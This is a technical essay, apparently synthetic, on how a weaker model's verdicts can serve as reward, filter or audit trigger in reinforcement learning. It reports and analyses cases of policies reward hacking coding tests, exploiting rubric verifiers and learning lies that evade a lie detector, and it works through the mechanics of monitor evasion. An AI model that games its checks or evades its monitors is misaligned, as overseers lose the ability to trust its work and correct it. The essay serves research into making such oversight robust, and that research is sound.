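# A Weaker Model's Verdicts in Training: Reward, Filter or Audit Trigger

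## A weaker model as judge, and three uses of its verdict

Developers finish training a large language model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to the same prompt, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a set of software tests, a person or a second language model, sometimes one less capable than the model in training. The model in training is the policy. The weak judge, or monitor when it looks for misbehaviour, is the less capable, more trusted model that assesses the policy's outputs. The verdict is the score or flag it gives to one response.

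The verdict's effect depends largely on how the developer uses it. If the developer adds it to the reward, the policy learns from it, including any mistakes in it. A verdict kept out of training altogether can only inform people.

### Learning from scored samples

In one round of training, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, each response gets a reward, and an optimiser shifts the policy's weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the general shape of the update, which for whole responses comes to:

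$$A_i = r_i - b, \qquad \Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $y_i$ to prompt $x$, $b$ is a baseline, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, produces that response. The advantage $A_i$ is the difference between the reward and the baseline. Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the effect is. A common baseline is the average reward of the responses to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm popular for reasoning tasks, uses that average and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each response is therefore compared only with other responses to the same prompt, and if they all earn the same reward,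 that prompt provides no training signal.

The formula does not account for why a response scored well, so the update treats a reward hack, a response that earns high reward without doing what the developers intended, exactly like a genuine success. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the gap between the objective developers have in mind, which they cannot measure, and the proxy they can. The two agree fairly well early in training but diverge as optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's own training data.

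Hacks need no encouragement. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on coding problems with a loophole in the tests. Without a monitor, every run on their standard problem set ended in hacking, though no prompt or earlier fine-tuning had suggested it. Loopholes of this sort are common, too. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal, and found hacks in 22% of the tasks. (The models had instructions to cheat, so the figure counts exploitable tasks. It does not tell how often a model would exploit them unasked.)

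### Why pick a weaker judge

The most obvious reason to use a model as judge, and a cheap one in particular, is volume. Wong and colleagues' coding runs lasted 400 steps with 256 responses per step. That makes 102,400 responses per run and about a million over the ten runs of each configuration, too many for people to read, and the policy had only four billion parameters. Lambert's RLHF Book attributes the rise of language models as judges to the cost of human preference data, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Variation in Verification* that developers who use a frontier model by default may waste compute where a simpler judge would do. Wong and colleagues' main judge, however, was Qwen3 235B, which has almost sixty times the parameters of the policy. Most controlled experiments also use a judge at least as strong as the policy, which limits what we can learn from them about weak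 judges.

Trust is another reason to use a weaker model as judge. By the time a new model is in training, developers have usually tested its predecessor, deployed it and seen how it fails. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), Google DeepMind's plan for overseeing models it does not fully trust, also bases trust partly on limited capability. It counts a monitoring model as trusted if the model is at level D2 or lower on a scale of how well it could escape detection, and if its written reasoning seldom mentions letting suspicious behaviour pass. OpenAI similarly used GPT-4o to monitor one of its stronger models.

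The evidence that an older model will not share the new one's faults is more mixed. If the judge and the policy make the same mistakes, the judge will approve the responses it should catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Errors coincided more when models shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. After controlling for these factors, errors still coincided more when both models were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as their capability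 increases.

A weak judge's lower accuracy makes its errors less like the policy's. But if the judge is the policy's own predecessor, the shared developer and perhaps shared architecture make their errors more alike, so on this count alone a weak model from another developer is probably the better choice. Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and at that level the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones ($10/(1+9\times0.21)\approx3.5$). A different kind of judge may also make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), large language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of grader. These figures all concern wrong answers and wrong grades, so they don't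 show whether an older model shares the policy's readiness to cheat, which is the fault a developer would most like it to lack.

### What a weaker judge misses

A judge's recall is the share of reward hacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest responses that it flags. When the judge gives a score, the developer chooses the cut-off for flagging a response, and a cut-off that flags more responses raises both rates. Wong and colleagues' judge scored responses from 0 to 10, and they set the cut-off to flag about 5% of honest responses in a validation set.

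The main ground for hoping that a weak judge can cope is that checking tends to be easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, three models graded the steps of their own solutions, and on all but a few problems each graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right in the first place. There, though, checker and solver were the same model. Zhou and colleagues changed the solver and kept the checker. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers that came from Llama-3.1-8B, and only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger model. Weak models slip in visible ways, for instance by contradicting themselves, while a strong model tends to carry an early mistake coherently through to the end. (A stronger checker does not always do much better against such errors.)

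Judges can also wrongly reject honest answers. They tend to work out their own solution and compare the answer with it. On hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. Kim and colleagues found that a judge that marks by its own answers underrates any model more accurate than itself, because it can't credit a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong.

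However, a policy that interferes with its tests may leave traces that a judge can recognise without being able to solve the problem, so recall could well be high on crude hacks even where it is poor on subtle errors. A developer can also give the weaker model help that the stronger one lacks. Zeng and colleagues gave weaker models the code of automatic graders and many rounds in which to find and repair flaws. Of 295 tasks that the stronger Claude Opus 5 could at first exploit, 201 withstood three further attempts after the repairs. This is an encouraging sign of what a weak model can find, but Claude Opus 5 was not learning from those attempts, whereas a policy in training learns over thousands of samples which hacks get through.

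### Where the verdict can go

Suppose the policy answers a coding problem with a program that passes the tests, and the judge gives the response 8 out of 10 for suspicion. That score is over the threshold, so the response is flagged.

The developer can put the flag into the reward, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward given by the tests. The penalty is either the same for every flag or proportional to the judge's score. In tasks without tests, the judge's score may be the whole reward. The penalty lowers the response's advantage, and if the advantage falls below zero, the update makes the response less likely. A hack that the judge doesn't flag still gets the full reward.

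The flag can also decide whether a response is used in training at all. Under screening, the developer leaves flagged responses out of the update, so they earn neither reward nor punishment. Best-of-n uses scores instead of flags. The policy samples n responses, and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest, either to show to a user or to train on. The RLHF Book lists this kind of reranking alongside reward as ordinary uses of the same scoring model, so a developer who has built a judge for one can also use it for the other. Filtering is gentler than a penalty because it never pushes the policy away from a flagged response. It still shapes what the policy learns, since the policy trains only on responses that pass the filter.

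The third use leaves the training signal alone and sends the flagged response to a person. The reviewer may find the loophole in the tests and close it, stop the run, or decide that the judge was wrong. A held-out audit is more strictly separated from training. Its result never enters the reward or the selection of training data, and the developer uses it to decide whether a model passes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 2026, describes how the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and then monitored them with a classifier modified so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

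### A running example

We can compare these uses with a small numerical example. A response to a coding task gets a reward of 3 if it passes the tests and 0 otherwise. An honest response passes one time in three, and a hack always passes. The baseline is fixed at 1, the average reward for an honest response. The judge flags 80% of hacks and 5% of honest responses.

Most of these numbers are close to those in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. There, the policy received a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, though the example ignores the smaller reward. The policy solved about 35% of problems around the time hacking emerged, and the threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate. The 80% recall and the fixed baseline are assumptions. Under GRPO, the baseline would rise as hacks spread through the group, and the advantage of an honest success would shrink.

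With no judge, an honest pass has an advantage of 2 and an honest failure has an advantage of −1, and these cancel out over many attempts. A hack has an advantage of 2 every time, so hacking spreads.

Now add the judge. Out of ten hacks it flags eight and misses two, on average, and the two may differ from the eight in some respect. If missed hacks get a better signal than flagged ones, the updates make whatever sets them apart more common, and the judge's recall falls. This is evasion: a change in the policy, learned in training, that makes the judge miss misbehaviour it would otherwise have flagged. The policy needs no plan for this to happen. Some variety among the hacks and a difference in pay are enough, provided the judge's misses follow a pattern that training can pick up. A convenient name for the difference in pay is the evasion gain:

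$$\text{evasion gain} = \text{signal to a hack the judge misses} - \text{signal to the same hack if flagged}$$

The signal is the response's advantage in the update, or zero if the response is left out. The evasion gain measures how strongly each use of the verdict favours hacks that get past the judge. It can differ widely between uses even when the judge, policy and task are the same.

For every use, we need to know whether it reduces hacking and whether the judge still detects the hacking that remains. The number of flags is not enough to determine either. Suppose the judge in the example flags 50 of 1,000 responses from the trained policy. All 1,000 might be honest, since the judge's 5% false positive rate would produce about 50 flags. Or half might be hacks of a new kind that the judge flags only 5% of the time, which would give 25 flags from the hacks and 25 from the honest responses.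 Only a check that does not rely on this judge's verdicts can tell the two cases apart.

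## The verdict as reward

The verdict can be the whole reward, a proportional penalty or a fixed penalty. In all three forms it enters the advantage, so each round of training gives the policy feedback on which responses the judge accepts. The forms differ in how much of the reward depends on the judge and in which changes to a hack increase the reward.

### When the verdict is the whole reward

Some tasks, such as requests for medical advice, have no tests to run. For these, the reward is the judge's quality score, $s_i$, and the advantage is $A_i = s_i - b$. If the group average $b$ is 0.6, an answer that scores 0.9 has an advantage of 0.3, whether it deserved the score or the judge overrated it. If the judge gives a bad answer 0.9 when it misses the fault and 0.2 when it notices it, the evasion gain is 0.7.

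Even a gain of 0.7 matters, because there is no other reward to outweigh it. GRPO also rescales rewards, so a judge that scores from 0 to 1 affects training as strongly as one that scores from 0 to 100. Early in training, writing better answers may well be the easiest way to raise the score. As improvements get harder to find, exploiting the judge's errors becomes relatively easier.

### The evasion gain under a penalty

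In coding tasks the tests supply a reward $R$ and the judge's verdict reduces it. Let $s$ now stand for suspicion, from 0 to 1. The proportional and the fixed penalty give these rewards:

$$r_{\text{proportional}} = R - \lambda s, \qquad r_{\text{fixed}} = \begin{cases} R - P & \text{if } s \ge \tau \\ R & \text{if } s < \tau \end{cases}$$

Under a proportional penalty, any reduction in suspicion raises the reward. A hack whose suspicion score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 gains $0.2\lambda$, as much as one whose score falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the policy gets credit for partial progress towards fooling the judge. Under a fixed penalty $P$ with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5, a hack gains nothing by going from 0.9 to 0.7 and gains the full $P$ when its score drops below the threshold. The policy therefore learns less about the judge from each response, though over thousands of samples some hacks may score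 below the threshold by chance, and training reinforces those.

With a fixed penalty of 3 in the running example, where the baseline is 1, each kind of response gets the following advantage:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hack, missed | 3 | +2 |
| Hack, flagged | 0 | −1 |
| Honest pass, not flagged | 3 | +2 |
| Honest pass, flagged | 0 | −1 |
| Honest failure, not flagged | 0 | −1 |
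| Honest failure, flagged | −3 | −4 |

The evasion gain is the difference between the top two rows:

$$(R - b) - (R - P - b) = P = 3$$

The test reward and the baseline cancel, so under a fixed penalty the evasion gain always equals the penalty. The average signal on hacking depends on the judge's recall $\rho$ as well:

$$(R - b) - \rho P = 2 - 0.8 \times 3 = -0.4$$

Honest attempts average −0.15, because the judge wrongly penalises 5% of them. Hacking therefore does worse on average than honest work, so the penalty works as intended. Wong and colleagues did a similar calculation for a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time and got an expected reward of 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

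But a missed hack still has an advantage of +2, the same as an honest success, so a penalty can suppress hacking overall and still reinforce the hacks that the judge misses. A larger penalty doesn't help with this. Raising it to $P = 6$ lowers the average signal on hacking to −2.8 but doubles the evasion gain to 6. At $P = 1.5$ the gain is only 1.5, but a flagged hack keeps an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces hacks even when the judge catches them.

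The average is also only a snapshot. Suppose that of 100 hacks, 80 are of a kind the judge always flags and 20 are of a kind it always misses. Assume as well, as a simplification of the real update, that each kind grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to its advantage. After training time $t$ the number of hacks is

$$80\,e^{-t} + 20\,e^{2t}$$

The total amount of hacking falls by about 5%, then rises and does not fall again. By the time it reaches its lowest point, the judge's recall has dropped from 80% to 67%, and from then on the average signal on hacking is positive. The number of flags falls throughout, so a developer who watched only the flags would think the training was working.

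The outcome can be better than this. The policy may never find the kind of hack the judge misses, and if the judge's misses are random, there is no such kind. The outcome can also be worse, because GRPO takes its baseline from the group. Suppose all ten responses to a prompt are hacks and the judge flags eight. The tests give all ten the same reward, so only the verdict separates them. The two missed hacks then have an advantage of +2 and the eight flagged ones −0.5. A penalty of 0.3 gives the same advantages as a penalty of 3, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty. So once hacks fill whole groups, a small penalty trains the policy to evade the judge as strongly as a large one. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that mix hacks with honest attempts, which is a reason to make it large early in training, while most attempts are still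 honest.

### A weaker and a stronger verifier on the same task

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where the verdict is the whole reward. Each prompt came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as a fact that a good answer should mention. A language model, the verifier, marked every criterion as met or unmet. In their data all the weights were positive, so the reward was the weight of the credited criteria as a share of the total:

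$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad g_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

If the verifier credits criterion $k$ by mistake, the policy receives $w_k / \sum_k w_k$, the same reward it would have received for meeting the criterion. This is the evasion gain for one criterion, and under a rubric with twenty criteria the policy has twenty chances to obtain such a gain.

The main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. It was trained with GRPO on medical and science questions, with two runs per subject that differed only in the verifier, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A reference panel of three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were never used in the reward. The panel is a fairly good substitute for expert judgement,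 since on a separate set of answers its members matched human experts about as well as human graders match each other.

To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues measured, every 25 steps, the share by weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This incorrect-credit rate is a cautious measure, because it excludes any credit that even one panel member accepts.

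| | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Incorrect-credit rate, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Incorrect-credit rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
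| Last HealthBench score | 0.277 at step 450 | 0.316 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's grades improved much less and levelled off. By the end of training, the whole panel would have refused about two thirds of the policy's new credits in medicine. That share started at 39%, but part of the starting figure may be noise, because a verifier whose verdicts vary between checkpoints will give some new credits that have nothing to do with training. The rise of about 25 points is better evidence that the policy had learned to exploit the verifier.

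On HealthBench, an external benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The training reward, however, reached its maximum at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop would have trained for hundreds of steps too long.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it writes with it. Within each run, it tracked the panel's grades (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did.

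The study doesn't compare the verifiers with the policy on a common task. GPT-OSS-120B is far larger than the 7B policy and surely more capable. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, but it was probably stronger than the policy too, so "weak" here means weaker than the other verifier. A judge weaker than the policy could do much worse. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another candidate verifier, agreed with the panel on only 62% of the medical criteria, and nearly all its mistakes were giving credit that the panel would have withheld.

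The repeats with larger policies come closest to testing relative strength. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier on the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues also trained the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Although the 32B model may be about level with GPT-4o-mini in general ability, the incorrect-credit rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at every policy size, though the larger policies earned better grades from the panel. The similar rates suggest that the verifier's own accuracy mattered more than the gap in ability between it and the policy, at least in this range. The evidence is thin because each configuration had a single training run and the larger policies trained for slightly fewer steps. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which studies the same question, cautions more generally that language models are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning when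 they judge mathematics without being given examples.

A stronger verifier did not fix faults in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained model to the original on 86% of prompts when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it compared the answers without one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid, so padding an answer could raise its score. The verifier mostly applied the rubric correctly, and the fault was in the rubric. HealthBench can't settle which preference is right, because it also grades by rubric, with about three quarters of the weight on things to include. Overall quality judged without the rubric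 fell further with the weaker verifier, by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.95 under the stronger one.

### Lie detectors: design and the effect of recall

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) centers its experiment on detector errors that withhold a penalty, rather than giving undeserved credit as a rubric verifier's errors do. The paper introduces a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which a user asks about an awkward fact the assistant knows, such as a fault in its own product. Each conversation has a truthful reply and a deceptive one that directly contradicts the facts in the prompt.

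They trained a lie detector on 5% of the data and simulated the labelling of the rest. Replies the detector flagged went to a careful, expensive labeller, who marked down any lie. The others went to a cheap labeller, who preferred lies to the truth. The rewards behind the labels were +2 for a missed lie, +1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. A missed lie therefore earned 3 more than a caught one, the same evasion gain as in the coding example. At 80% recall, the average reward for lying was again −0.4, compared here with +1 for the truth.

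The detector was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, rather than a weaker language model. It read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that the policy started from, so it could use whatever that model represented about truth and falsehood. A weak judge that reads only the text of a reply lacks this advantage. The lies were also easy to check because the prompt contained the facts that contradicted them.

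Cundy and Gleave varied the detector's recall by moving its threshold, and trained a policy with GRPO at each setting. When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained policy's replies were lies, compared with 93% when it caught 57%. The change came abruptly at a recall of about 70%. Below that, the policies lied in the great majority of their replies and almost always got past the detector they had trained on.

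Average rewards can't explain where the change came. At recall $\rho$, a lie earns $2 - 3\rho$ on average, which is less than the truth earns whenever $\rho$ is above one third. A policy that couldn't distinguish the lies the detector missed from those it caught should therefore have been honest at 57% recall. The trained policy still lied at that recall because it had learned the kind of lie that the detector missed.

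It is harder to explain why the policies stayed honest at high recall, since a missed lie always earned the highest reward. The reason is probably that the verdict reached the policy only indirectly. The detector influenced the labels, the labels trained a reward model (a network that predicts which reply a labeller would prefer), and only the reward model scored the policy's replies. When the detector missed few lies, the reward model's training data contained few examples of highly rewarded lies, and it could not learn what set them apart. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second reward model directly on the true rewards. It recognised about 35% of the missed lies as missed at a detector recall of 88%, and about 55% at a recall of 70%. Policies trained on this more accurate reward model needed a more accurate detector to stay honest. The effect seems too small to be the full explanation,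 since the share of lies rose from about 25% to about 90% as recall fell from 88% to 70%.

When a judge scores the policy's responses live, its verdicts train the policy directly, with no reward model in between to blur the judge's errors. The recall that was enough in this experiment may well be too low for that setup.

The detector was still of some use after the policy learned to evade it. In the run with 57% recall, most of the lies scored just under the threshold, and many still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. The policy had learned to beat one setting of the detector, as one would roughly expect from a reward that changes only at the threshold.

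### Staying close to the starting model, and who writes the training data

GRPO usually includes a charge for drifting away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' outputs and multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. In theory, the best policy under such a charge is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. A missed lie earns 1 more than the truth, so training with this charge can multiply its odds relative to the truth by up to $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ that is a factor of 2.7, which would hardly matter if the starting model seldom lied in a way the detector misses. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in these experiments, the factor is about 22,000, and at 0.05 it is nearly 500 million. (The true reward came from a learned model and training stops before it reaches the optimum,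 so these numbers show the direction and little more.)

When Cundy and Gleave used a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the share of lies fell towards zero as they raised $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta$ below 0.05, about 90% of the replies were undetected lies. $\beta$ mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. Staying close to the starting model helps only because that model was mostly honest. The penalty also slows down the learning the developer wants, and Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models now use ever lower coefficients. For comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a coefficient of 0.01.

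The other large effect came from the choice of algorithm. GRPO is on-policy, so the policy trains on responses it has just written. Cundy and Gleave also trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a fixed set of paired responses rather than ones the policy writes during training. Under DPO, the share of lies stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall and rose gradually as recall fell. At around 90% recall, it stayed below 10% even when $\beta$ was very small.

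A GRPO policy writes several replies to the same question and learns which ones received higher rewards, so it can learn what distinguishes a missed lie from a caught one. A DPO policy sees only one pair of replies per question, which gives it little information about why one lie passed and another didn't. It mostly learned how often the labels favoured lying. DPO therefore avoided evasion by exploring less, but exploration is much of the reason developers use on-policy training for hard tasks.

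In a variant of the experiment closer to an automatic penalty, nobody reviewed the flagged replies, and each one got −1 even if it was true. The results were much the same for recall between 50% and 90%, but above 90%, lying increased again. To catch nearly every lie, the detector had to flag many truthful replies too, and those false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what the detector reacts to. These results are preliminary and noisy (at 95% recall, one policy lied far more than the rest), but they are a reason to doubt the advice to lower the threshold until the judge catches everything, at least when no person checks the flags.

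### Does training on a detector always teach evasion?

Some writers on AI safety treat evasion as the certain result of training on a detector. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects the main statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts means "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". Zvi Mowshowitz went further in 2025, arguing that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to inspect how it got there, because training on those methods teaches the model to defeat them. John Wentworth extends the objection to judges of the output itself, arguing that they reward bad behaviour that looks good.

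Neel Nanda replies that all alignment training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Ruling out every such signal would rule out all alignment training, so the question is which signals developers can safely use. The essay broadly agrees, but warns that a signal is much more useful for evaluation if developers have kept it out of training.

Yudkowsky's "partially" fits the arithmetic of the penalty. With the numbers above, training pushes against hacking on average (−0.4) and towards evasion among the hacks that remain (a gain of 3). The pressure to evade exists whenever the judge misses some of the hacks that the policy samples. But the two studies above had mixed results, so it would be wrong to claim that evasion always follows. All four runs with GPT-4o-mini as verifier ended in growing exploitation, and so did the GRPO runs with a lie detector of low recall. Under GPT-OSS-120B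 the incorrect-credit rate never reached zero, but it didn't grow either. With a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, the trained policies were mostly honest.

A newer experiment with a proportional penalty supports the same conclusion. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and subtracted $\lambda$ times a probe's suspicion score from a reward of 1 for passing the tests. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions were cheats. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, the share was 1–5%, and the probe still recognised the remaining cheats. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the share was 81%, no real improvement, because a cheat with the highest possible suspicion score still earned 0.5 while an honest failure earned nothing, so the policy could gain from cheating without evading the probe.

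This probe read the policy's own activations while the policy was writing, so it resembles a weaker judge even less than the lie detector did. The runs were also short, mostly 120 steps and at most 360, and a policy might learn to evade the probe with more training.

Jiang and colleagues also tried some much simpler detectors that use only the finished files, and these are better evidence of what a weak judge can do. One classified solutions by the words they contained. At the start, it ranked a cheat above an honest solution 96% of the time. After 240 steps of training with its score as the penalty, it did so only 14% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, and cheats again made up 46% of the passing solutions in training. The probe, which was not used in that run, still flagged 96% of the cheats. Another detector was a small classifier over 22 features of the code and the tests.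 It contained far less knowledge of programming than the policy, yet the policy did not learn to evade it in 240 steps, and the cheating rate was 1.2%. This is probably because a policy can reword a cheat and still cheat, whereas most of the 22 features describe the structure of the files, which is harder to disguise when the cheat consists of rewriting the tests.

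## Which errors of a weak judge a policy learns to exploit

Jiang and colleagues' word-based detector was highly accurate before training and worse than chance once the policy had trained against it. Its early accuracy did not predict this, because accuracy before training is an average over the responses the policy writes at the start. Training then moves the policy towards responses that receive higher rewards, some of them only because the judge gets them wrong. The damage depends on whether the judge's errors have a pattern the policy can reproduce, and on whether the judge accepts bad responses or rejects good ones.

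### Random and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, among responses of the same true quality, its occurrence doesn't depend on the content of the prompt or the response. A systematic error does depend on that content, for instance on a keyword or a layout. The policy can learn to exploit a systematic error because it is rewarded every time it produces the same feature. It can't learn to repeat a random error in its favor, because the error occurs independently for each response, even when the responses are similar.

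Both kinds can go in either direction. Undue acceptance means passing a bad response, which for a monitor is a missed hack. Undue rejection means failing a good response, which for a monitor is a flag on honest work. (Research on verifiers, the automatic checkers that supply the reward in tasks with definite answers, calls undue acceptance a "false positive", because a pass counts as the positive result. For a monitor the positive result is a flag, so the same term means the opposite mistake.)

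For random errors, a single number describes the effect on training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses Youden's index,

$$J = 1 - \delta_{\text{rej}} - \delta_{\text{acc}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{rej}}$ is the share of good responses the judge rejects and $\delta_{\text{acc}}$ the share of bad responses it accepts. $J$ is also the gap in expected reward between a good response and a bad one, $(1-\delta_{\text{rej}}) - \delta_{\text{acc}}$. If both rates are 10%, $J$ is 0.8, so the signal is a fifth weaker but still favours good responses. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours the bad ones.

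Experiments mostly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, grouping the responses to each prompt and reversing every test result in a random share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within a point of the clean run's 0.89, though the uncertainty allows a loss of about three points at 20%. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of all its advantages, so on average the update is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, where $p$ is the share of groups reversed. Reversing results for single responses or single tests did more harm, lowering the best score by four or five points at a rate of 10%, probably because it changes which response in a group looks best.

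### Three judges with the same accuracy

Suppose the judge's pass or fail is the whole reward. Of 100 responses from the starting policy, 90 are honest attempts, half of them correct, and 10 are shortcuts that are never correct. Three judges each make ten mistakes:

- The strict judge rejects all 20 honest attempts that use an unusual layout, of which ten are correct.
- The lenient judge accepts all ten shortcuts.
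- The erratic judge gives the wrong verdict on a random tenth of the responses.

Suppose also that training changes how often the policy takes each approach but can't make its honest attempts succeed more often. The approach with the highest average reward then takes over.

| Judge | Average reward, honest attempt | Average reward, shortcut | Correct responses after training | Judge's accuracy after training |
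|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 (0 in the unusual layout) | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Lenient | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Erratic | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 90% |

All three judges start out 90% accurate, and 45% of the policy's initial responses are correct. With the strict judge, the policy stops using the unusual layout, and the judge's errors disappear. With the lenient judge, the policy ends up taking only shortcuts, and every verdict is wrong. A developer who watched only the reward would think the lenient judge's run went best, because its reward rises from 0.55 to 1, while the strict judge's rises from 0.35 to 0.5.

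Egashira and colleagues found much the same split in real training. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on long decimal sums. An exact checker, not a judge model, marked the answers, and the researchers added one type of error to it at a time. Random errors at moderate rates mainly slowed learning. So did rejecting correct answers, even in an extreme test where the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at the sums.

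Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker also accepted answers that were close, by about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer, and the policies stopped improving well below the level the clean run reached. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors by having the checker accept close answers only on one side of the true value. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo.

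In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that accuracy was 64% with one word and 0.6% with another, compared with 86% under the exact checker. The first word tended to open an ordinary worked answer, so the policy could use it and still do the sum. The second came with a style of answer in which the policy stopped calculating properly. Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's effect by taking the responses that contain it and averaging the advantage an exact checker would give them. If the average is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training collapses. A rare trigger with a negative average tends to die out before it does harm.

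A judge's accuracy before training is some guide to whether it will improve the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But they also report a checker that was far more accurate than its rival on fixed answers and improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### Seven faulty checkers and an exact one

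*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true quality of each response, which is unknown in most experiments. Access rules determine whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features of the situation, such as the user's role. The policy, a four-billion-parameter model, must explain the decision by citing the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can compute exactly which features mattered, and an explanation scores well if it cites those and no others.

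Arunkumar and colleagues trained the policy against seven types of degraded checker while an exact checker scored every response in parallel. Before training, they also measured each checker's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. An error of 0.5 is chance. The policy started at a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

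| Checker used as reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Works from rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.04 | 0.821 |
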